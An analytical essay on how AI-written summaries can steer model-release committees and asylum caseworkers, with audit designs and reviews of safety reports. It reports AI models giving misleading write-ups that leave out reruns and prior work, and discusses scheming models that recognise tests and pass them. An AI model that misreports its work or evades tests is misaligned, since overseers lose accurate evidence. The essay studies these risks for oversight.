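People can compare a recommendation with what happens later. Suppose an AI summarizer writes a page on each of 20 released models and ends each page by rating the model 80 percent likely to be safe. If only ten turn out to be safe, the ratings were almost certainly too optimistic, because accurate ratings would lead to ten or fewer safe models only about three times in a thousand. Twenty pages without ratings could be just as misleading, but they would contain no predictions to check, and every line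 on them could be true.

A summarizer could build up a good score while making mistakes that nobody sees. The committee learns how released models behave but may never find out whether a model it rejected was safe, and serious harm may take years to appear. In asylum cases, successful appeals reveal some wrongful refusals, but people who wrongly receive asylum have no reason to appeal.

A reader can also compare a recommendation with the evidence beside it. Suppose a poor selection rule fills the page with eight passes, but the summarizer has seen all 40 results and honestly puts the model's chance of being safe at 8 percent. If the page includes that figure, the committee will ask why it is so low when the results shown are all passes, and that would expose the omission. This comparison can catch accidental steering, but a summarizer deliberately steering toward release could report a high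 number.

Explicit recommendations also make it easier to establish who was responsible. Because Morton Thiokol's engineers had recommended delaying the Challenger launch, the presidential commission could show that their managers had overruled them. That would have been harder to show if the engineers had only presented charts.

On the other hand, a recommendation can distract readers from the selection of evidence as well as anchor them. A committee that spends its meeting arguing about "we recommend release" may never ask how the summarizer chose the eight results. Similarly, some of the voters Epstein and colleagues studied searched less when a box named the better candidate. Adding a recommendation could therefore make one part of the summarizer's influence easier to notice and the rest harder to notice.

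### A recommendation in a separate document

The committee could keep most of the benefits by receiving the recommendation in a separate document. Each member would first read the evidence and record a provisional decision with reasons, then open the recommendation. Members whose decisions differed from it would have to find out why before the final vote.

Some evidence supports making people decide first. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested several ways to make people think before accepting an AI system's advice, including asking them for their own answer before showing them the system's. Taken together, these designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the recommendation and an explanation immediately.

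The main risk is that members will stick too closely to their provisional decisions. In 1997, Nigel Harvey and Ilan Fischer found that people moved only about 20 to 30 percent of the way toward an adviser's estimate. Suppose a member reads the eight passes and thinks the model is 80 percent likely to be safe, then opens a separate assessment that gives 8 percent. If she moves 30 percent of the way, she ends at about 58 percent. That is still far too high, but she would refuse release because she requires 75 percent. A smaller disagreement might not change her decision, even if the assessment was right.

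The summarizer should write the recommendation before it learns which way the committee is leaning, because otherwise it could adjust its advice to please the members. A second AI system working from the full record might write a better one, since it would have no briefing of its own to defend. Even if the committee chose never to open the recommendation, an auditor could later compare it with the briefing and investigate any large disagreement.

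This procedure takes time, so it suits a model release better than an emergency. It would also be hard to use for every asylum claim, but the Home Office could use it for a sample of cases. Asking an AI system to recommend asylum decisions, even in sealed documents, would raise legal and ethical problems, though.

### Whether disclosure helps

A simpler response is to tell readers about the summarizer's interests, but experiments on disclosure give little reason to think that this would protect them. On the release committee's page, the warning might read "the company that built this model also built the system that wrote this summary".

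In 2005, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore published an experiment in which people estimated the value of jars of coins. The estimators saw each jar briefly from a distance, while their advisers could examine it closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was accurate, and others if it was high. Some of the estimators whose advisers were paid for high estimates learned about this conflict of interest, and the advisers knew that they would.

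Disclosure led the conflicted advisers to exaggerate more, raising their average suggestion from about $20 to about $24. Estimators who knew about the conflict discounted the advice more heavily, but not enough to offset the exaggeration, and their average estimate rose from about $17 to about $18. They earned less than estimators who didn't know about the conflict. Cain and colleagues suggested that some advisers exaggerated because they expected estimators to discount their advice, and that others felt the warning entitled them to give biased advice.

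An AI system might not react to disclosure as those advisers did, because its developer could keep its instructions the same whether or not readers were warned. But readers may still fail to correct for the bias. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, tested this with a chatbot that advised people choosing between two index fund providers.

One provider charged less for each purchase, and the other took a smaller share of the final value. If x is the amount someone pays in each period, β the purchase fee and α the share taken at the end, the final value is proportional to:

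(x − β) × (1 − α)

Suppose provider A charges £1 per purchase and 4 percent of the final balance, while provider B charges £4 and 1 percent. Someone who pays in £50 each time does better with A, because 49 × 0.96 is about 47.0 and 46 × 0.99 is about 45.5. Someone who pays in £200 each time does better with B. Market growth multiplies both results equally, so it doesn't change which provider is better for a given investor. The researchers could therefore tell whether the chatbot had helped or harmed each participant.

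A random draw determined which provider the chatbot promoted. Compared with no advice, the chatbot raised the share of people choosing the better provider by 23.6 percentage points when it promoted that one, and lowered it by 29.3 points when it promoted the worse one. Some participants learned that the chatbot came from their bank and that the bank had a financial interest in their choice, but this made no significant difference to the chatbot's influence.

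The bank's chatbot also influenced choices more than human advisers who earned a commission. It raised the share of good choices by 9.9 points more than they did when promoting the better provider, and lowered it by 13.6 points more when promoting the worse one. Most of these advisers were not professionals, but the gap narrowed and remained when the researchers added people who reported working as financial advisers. Greubel and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Salvi and colleagues, in which telling shoppers about sponsorship did not significantly reduce a chatbot's success in selling sponsored products.

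These chatbots argued for a product, so the results don't show how disclosure would work for an evidence-only briefing, where it might work even less well. A reader who knows that an adviser is biased can at least discount the recommendation, but a reader who sees a warning beside eight true statements can't tell which to doubt or what else she needs to know. A more useful disclosure would describe the summarizer's record, such as "an audit found that this system left serious failures out of 12 of its last 50 pages", though someone would have to do that audit first.

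### An audit that compares decisions

An auditor can measure steering directly by giving different readers different summaries of the same record and comparing their decisions. The Home Office's pilot was less informative because caseworkers with the tool and those without it handled different cases, and differences between applicants could have hidden the tool's effect.

An audit of the asylum tool could use anonymized transcripts from closed cases, so that the results would not affect any applicant. Every caseworker would receive the full transcript, as Home Office policy requires. Half would also receive the AI summary, and the other half a version to which independent specialists had restored any important omissions. Each would then decide the claim. The two groups should reach similar decisions if caseworkers base them on the transcript, so a difference would show that the summary is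 influencing them.

If 30 caseworkers each decided 20 claims, the audit would cover 600 decisions, 300 with each version. That would be enough to reliably detect a rise in the grant rate from 20 to 30 percent, assuming the decisions were independent. Reading 20 transcripts would take each caseworker two or three working days at the speeds recorded in the pilot.

Comparing average grant rates could still miss a problem, because the original summaries might make caseworkers more likely to grant some claims and less likely to grant others, leaving the average unchanged. The auditor should therefore also measure how often caseworkers disagree about the same claim. Some disagreement is normal. In a 2007 study of US asylum decisions, Jaya Ramji-Nogales and colleagues found that Colombian applicants had a 5 percent chance of success before one Miami judge and an 88 percent chance before another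 in the same building.

To separate the summary's effect from this ordinary disagreement, the auditor can compare pairs of caseworkers who read the same version with pairs who read different ones. Suppose 60 percent would grant a particular claim after reading version A, and 30 percent after reading version B. Two caseworkers who read the same version would disagree 45 percent of the time, averaged over the two versions. Two who read different versions would disagree 54 percent of the time. In general:

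extra disagreement = (grant rate with A − grant rate with B)²

Here the extra disagreement is 0.3², or nine percentage points. Because the difference is squared, the claims version A helps can't cancel out the claims it harms. Squaring also means that a small increase in disagreement can reflect a large effect on individual claims, although an auditor would need more decisions to measure it precisely.

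The same method would work for a release committee's briefings, with stand-ins reading them in the committee's place. The auditor wouldn't need to know the summarizer's prompt or how its model works. The audit would also work whether or not a briefing contained a recommendation, because it measures what readers decide.

The audit would also need a third group that reads only the full record, as in the proposed experiment on slanted pages. Without it, an auditor comparing two AI summaries could miss an omission they shared. If both left out the applicant's second arrest, caseworkers might reach the same decisions with either one, and the auditor would find nothing wrong.

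## AI-written safety briefings before a model is released

AI systems already help to choose the evidence people see about other AI systems. In August 2026 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that the filters that stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon had not run for eleven months on the platforms where contractors chat with the models to help train them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that about 50,000 people could use the models without these filters. To check for misuse, Anthropic had a model, Claude Sonnet 5, read everything they had typed.

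The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from exercises in which testers deliberately attacked the models. Staff read those 62, plus 30 from the exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

Nobody could have read 133 million exchanges, so using a model to choose transcripts was sensible. But the staff's conclusion depends on how well Claude Sonnet 5 chose them. Reading a random sample of the transcripts it did not choose would be a weak check, because even if all 3,000 transcripts in a sample were harmless, the true rate of misuse could still be as high as one in 1,000. A more informative check would be to plant some transcripts of known misuse and count how many the model flags.

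A release committee is in a similar position if AI agents write its 40 tests, run them and summarize the results.

### True findings with a shared flaw

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the AI Security Institute, a British government body, consider what could go wrong as agents take over more of this work. They focus on the overall safety assessment, which they treat as an estimate of the probability that the next model is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective). They argue that this estimate can be badly wrong even if nobody sabotages the research and every finding in it is correct.

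Part of the difficulty is that researchers can't safely release a dangerous model to see whether it does harm, so they rely on substitutes such as honesty tests and then judge how much these reveal. The other part is combining the results. Suppose an agent writes ten papers, each with some evidence that the next model isn't scheming. The ten together are strong evidence if their possible errors are unrelated, but if they all assume the same theory of how models behave, they could all be wrong for the same reason.

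Suppose a committee starts out thinking a model is 50 percent likely to be safe, and safe models pass every test. If the testing method works, each test catches an unsafe model half the time. But there is a 40 percent chance that the method doesn't work because unsafe models recognize the tests and behave well, in which case they always pass. An unsafe model's chance of passing one test is therefore 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4, or 0.7.

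If five tests use five unrelated methods, the probability that an unsafe model passes them all is 0.7⁵, or about 0.17. If they all use one method, the probability is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5⁵, or about 0.42, because a flaw in that method ruins every test. The table shows how confident the committee should be that the model is safe.

| Tests passed | Each test uses an unrelated method | All tests use one method |
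|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 59% |
| 5 | 86% | 70% |
| 10 | 97% | 71% |

A committee that requires a 75 percent probability should refuse this model after five passes from one method, but it will release the model if it counts them as five independent passes. More tests of the same kind hardly help, because they can never raise the probability above 71 percent. Three passes from three unrelated methods give a probability of 74 percent.

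An evidence-only briefing leaves this calculation to its readers. Five reported passes look like five pieces of evidence, and the details of the methods are an obvious cut on a short page. If the full record describes the methods, a committee that absorbed it could notice the overlap and refuse to approve the release, so a briefing that omits them steers the committee toward release. Printing the totals doesn't help here. It was enough in the 40-test calculation only because that calculation treated the tests as independent.

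An AI system that gave an overall safety assessment could make the same mistake and report 86 percent, but the committee could at least question that figure.

The summarizer could group the results by method, as in "one method, five tests, all passed". It could also report whether the method has ever caught an unsafe model. Researchers sometimes train a model to misbehave so they can try their tests on it. In the calculation, if such a model failed at least one of the five tests, the method must work, and the new model's five passes would put its chance of being safe at 97 percent. If the misbehaving model passed all five, the method would almost certainly be broken, and the committee's estimate should stay at about 51 percent. Real methods are less clear-cut, since one that catches a crude example may miss a more capable model.

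Grouping only works for overlaps that somebody has noticed. A shared technique is easy to spot, but agents also share training data and biases, and so do the people who review their work. Bowkis and colleagues add that a group of papers can depend on one another even when no two of them do. Papers can also start to fail together when a new model gains an ability that all of them assumed it lacked. If nobody has noticed a shared flaw, reading the full record may not reveal it either.

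Human research has the same weakness, but Bowkis and colleagues expect it to be worse in research by AI agents. Training rewards agents for work that human judges approve of, so the errors that remain tend to be the ones people miss. Agents can also produce more papers than people have time to check, and make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. In one of the paper's examples, an agent names a file "scheming_test.py", which could reveal to the model that it is being tested.

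This argument identifies a risk that checking each finding separately won't remove, but without an experiment it can't show how often shared flaws mislead anyone.

If an agent picked a few key papers so that there was less to combine, the committee would have to trust its judgment about which papers matter, as Bowkis and colleagues point out, and that is the selection problem again. They suggest studying another approach, in which an agent condenses a large body of research into a few new papers. A separate agent reads only those papers and tries to predict the conclusions of the original research, and the first agent scores well if the predictions are right.

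That is close to asking whether an AI system would make the same decision after reading the briefing as after reading the full record. It might produce more faithful briefings, but it wouldn't expose a flaw that runs through all the original research, because a faithful briefing would reproduce the flaw.

### Reports that leave out the awkward part

Agents can also mislead when they describe their own results. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarizes a test by the research group Epoch AI. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialized chips to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper by human researchers, which the models had never seen. After an adjustment for speed, Sol's technique achieved 15 percent of the human technique's gain, and Fable 5's achieved none of it.

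Readers would have had trouble learning this from the models' write-ups. Both models had rerun nearly identical experiments, which can make a useless method look better by chance, and transcripts show that both recognized this. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol didn't mention them at all in its own. Both models described the new techniques at length and barely acknowledged the existing work they drew on. Owen and Bye conclude that the write-ups "weren't directly untrue" but left out that the methods were unhelpful, already known, or both.

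An omission like this could make a safety result almost useless to the committee, even if the result is true. In the 40-test calculation, an unsafe model passes each test 80 percent of the time. If an agent gives the model up to three attempts at a test and reports only that it passed, an unsafe model will pass 99 percent of the time.

Epoch AI tested only a few models on one task, and the task gave them a target to beat. An AI system summarizing somebody else's tests has less reason to inflate the results. But newer models left out similar things. GPT-6 Astra, which had probably seen the human paper in training, got the highest score with a method based partly on that paper and didn't mention it.

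Owen and Bye could not tell how much of the models' behavior was intentional cheating and how much was confusion. A model could also slant a briefing deliberately because it favored a particular decision. The committee's needs are much the same in every case. It needs the number of attempts as well as the result, and someone has to check that number against the logs.

### The competence shadow

A committee that reads an AI-written page may also overlook things that aren't on it. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) develops this idea for safety engineers, who try to list every way a machine could hurt someone. The "shadow" is whatever an AI system's analysis keeps people from considering. For example, an AI system trained on general robotics literature might list a care robot's possible mechanical failures and collisions. An engineer who starts from that list may never ask how someone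 with dementia would react to the robot.

Siddique describes four mechanisms and gives each a number, which is the share of the engineer's ability to find missing hazards that survives it.

| Mechanism | What happens | Share assumed to survive |
|---|---|---|
| Scope framing | Hazards outside the AI system's categories become harder to think of | 0.8 |
| Attention | The engineer spends most of the time checking the list instead of looking beyond it | 0.3 |
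| Confidence asymmetry | The engineer doubts and drops hazards that the AI system didn't report | 0.7 |
| Time compression | Managers shorten the schedule because the AI system was fast | 0.6 |

Siddique multiplies these together, which leaves about 10 percent. Suppose an engineer working alone would find 85 percent of the hazards and the AI system 65 percent. If the engineer reviews the AI system's list, the share they find between them is:

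0.65 + 0.35 × 0.10 × 0.85 = 0.68

The engineer would have done much better alone, but this result comes from Siddique's assumed values. Siddique calls them illustrative and "not empirically measured", and some look severe. Multiplying them may also count the same loss twice, since one reason people don't think of hazards outside a list is that they are busy checking it.

According to the paper, this arrangement matches the unaided engineer once the AI system finds at least 74 percent of hazards by itself. That figure appears to be a slip, since the paper's own formula gives 84 percent.

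Siddique compares four ways of dividing the work.

| Arrangement | Share of hazards found |
|---|---|
| The AI system drafts, and a person reviews | 68% |
| People and the AI system work separately, then combine their lists | 88% |
| People do the analysis, and the AI system only formats and cross-references it | 84% |
| A person does the analysis first, then the AI system looks for gaps | 90% |

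The comparison is uneven because the 88 percent is for three people and the 68 percent is for one. With one person, Siddique's formula for separate work gives 84 percent, slightly less than that person would find alone. The 90 percent for human analysis first also leaves out time pressure, although Siddique acknowledges that it affects this arrangement too. If managers cut the person's time by the same 40 percent, the result falls to 67 percent, which is no better than reviewing an AI draft. So if the model is roughly right, having people do their analysis first helps only when they get enough time to think.

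Siddique cites evidence that AI help can make people worse at a task. In a field experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues with 758 consultants, AI help lowered performance by 19 percentage points on work beyond the AI system's abilities. The consultants weren't looking for hazards, so the experiment supports the general worry better than it supports any number in the table.

A release committee could do its own analysis first in fairly little time. Before opening the AI-written page, each member would write down the harms that worry them most and the tests they expect to see. A member who has written "cyberattack instructions" will notice if the page doesn't mention them. The fact-checkers who did better with an AI system's evidence already had a particular sentence to check, but a committee also has to think of the right questions. Afterwards, the members could ask the AI system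 which harms they had missed.

### Who writes the documents now

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI seems to rely on evidence-only briefings for these decisions. Both companies' procedures call for documents that state a conclusion.

In October 2025 Anthropic completed a trial report on whether its model Claude Opus 4 might cause a catastrophe by acting against its developers' wishes. The report concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible (Anthropic, 2025). An internal team and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report, including evidence left out of the public version. According to Anthropic, both agreed with the level of risk but doubted some of the arguments and evidence. The company's rules did not yet require such a report for that model, so little depended on its conclusion.

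Anthropic's later reports cover more. The section on misalignment in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes eight numbered claims before giving an overall assessment, so readers can object to a particular step. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi rejected the sixth claim, that Anthropic would be somewhat likely to limit the harm from widespread misalignment it didn't know about. Thezvi argued that the company was unlikely to have done anything about a problem it hadn't detected.

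Documents that state conclusions can overlap too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, rates the risk of catastrophe from misalignment as low, "as set out in our August 2026 Risk Report". The card also describes new tests of the model, but it relies partly on the report, so agreement between the two is not fully independent confirmation.

At OpenAI, the leaders who decide whether to deploy a model receive an explicit recommendation. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that an internal Safety Advisory Group reads reports on the model's dangerous capabilities and safeguards, then recommends whether it is safe enough to deploy. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the leaders can reject that advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions.

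OpenAI has since extended this kind of review to training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any training run of this kind on their most advanced models. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", so the company doesn't think it can write them yet. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divided a model's development into research, staff use and public release. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move to the next stage, according to a Japanese news report on the document, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

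People are responsible for these documents. Anthropic's trial report lists human authors, and OpenAI has had a program for writing safety cases. Jasmine Wang was one of the program's leaders, according to *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter she wrote with her colleagues Korbak and Balesni after OpenAI dismissed all three.

Neither company appears to have said how much of the text AI systems draft, but they probably draft some of it. Claude writes most of the code that Anthropic adds to its products, and it would be surprising if staff never used it for a document of nearly 200 pages. Readers can't tell from the finished text. Siddique makes the same point about hazard tables, which can look identical whether an engineer thought through each line or accepted an AI system's draft. A line at the top stating which parts an AI system drafted, and from what material, would help a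 committee decide which parts to check more closely.

### A second reader

Before publishing the August report, Anthropic gave its model Claude Mythos 5 access to internal documents, code and Slack channels, and asked it whether the draft's section on misalignment misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted anything. The review took 24 minutes. The Next Web reports that Mythos 5 began by acknowledging its conflict of interest as a Claude model reviewing an assessment of Claude models.

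It judged the section candid and largely faithful, but found one part "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also objected to Anthropic blacking out an entire incident, which it considered among the most informative about how well Anthropic's models were aligned. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them with the report, but acknowledged that it would have addressed some of them in more detail if it had had more time.

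So an AI reviewer can compare a summary with the record it is based on and find something worth raising. That is encouraging, since AI judges of clinical notes did badly when asked an open-ended question about what was missing. But Mythos 5 was checking a draft, and a draft can narrow a reviewer's attention, as Siddique describes. The company would get a more independent check if a second author summarized the full record without seeing the first summary.

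A second summary helps more when the two authors tend to leave out different things. Suppose each author leaves out a serious failure 20 percent of the time. If their omissions are unrelated, both will leave it out 4 percent of the time. If the second author misses half of what the first one misses, the figure is 10 percent. If the two always leave out the same failures, it stays at 20 percent and the second summary adds nothing.

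Two copies of one model, given the same prompt, will probably make many of the same mistakes. Models from different companies should share fewer, but they learn from much of the same text, and people with similar tastes train them. A committee should therefore take a disagreement between two AI summaries seriously and put little weight on their agreement. A person who writes the second summary without AI help is more likely to make different mistakes. That person can read 40 test reports but not thousands of transcripts, and might have to work from a sample of those.

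Outside reviewers can bring new evidence as well as another point of view. METR (2026) reviewed the section of Anthropic's February risk report on the danger that a model could automate research and development. Anthropic had rated the risk as very low, based partly on a staff survey in which it had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR thought the survey was weak evidence in any case. The reviewers would probably have rejected the report's conclusion if they had seen only the evidence in the report, but they accepted it because of other evidence, including METR's own tests of the model.

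This casts doubt on the idea that careful readers need only good evidence. If Anthropic had published the section as an evidence-only briefing, careful readers might well have judged the risk to be higher than METR did. It is not a clear example of steering, because some of the additional evidence appeared after the report. METR was also happier with other work by Anthropic. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found the evidence in the risk report generally clear.

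Outside reviewers can sometimes publish their conclusions but not the evidence behind them. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other AI developers move faster. The public therefore got a judgment without most of its support, the reverse of a briefing that gives only evidence. METR partly made up for this by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know what is missing.

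The judgment is still useful because METR saw the material and has its own reputation to protect. When a company has good reason to keep its evidence secret, the public may only be able to learn from that evidence through an outside reviewer's conclusion.

Reviewers can also miss things because the company limits their access. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that staff from METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would examine its safety work from inside the company. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports complaints that the access is too narrow. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the four organizations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and none could read the company's Slack. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet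 for this kind of assessment, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

Mythos 5 could read the messages of Anthropic's staff, but it had an obvious conflict of interest and may share the blind spots of the models it was judging. OpenAI's outside assessors were independent but could not read the staff's messages, so they may never come across the conversation that would have changed their minds.

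That kind of access matters most for problems that nobody has written down. In its February report, Anthropic did not consider the contractors' platforms as a source of risk, although the biological weapons filters were off there at the time. The company has since raised its rating of the risk its models posed that month from very low to low. A second summary of the February evidence, even by an independent author, would have missed the problem too. Somebody had to ask about the platforms, and Von Arx argues for interviewing employees because they "tell you what you're missing".
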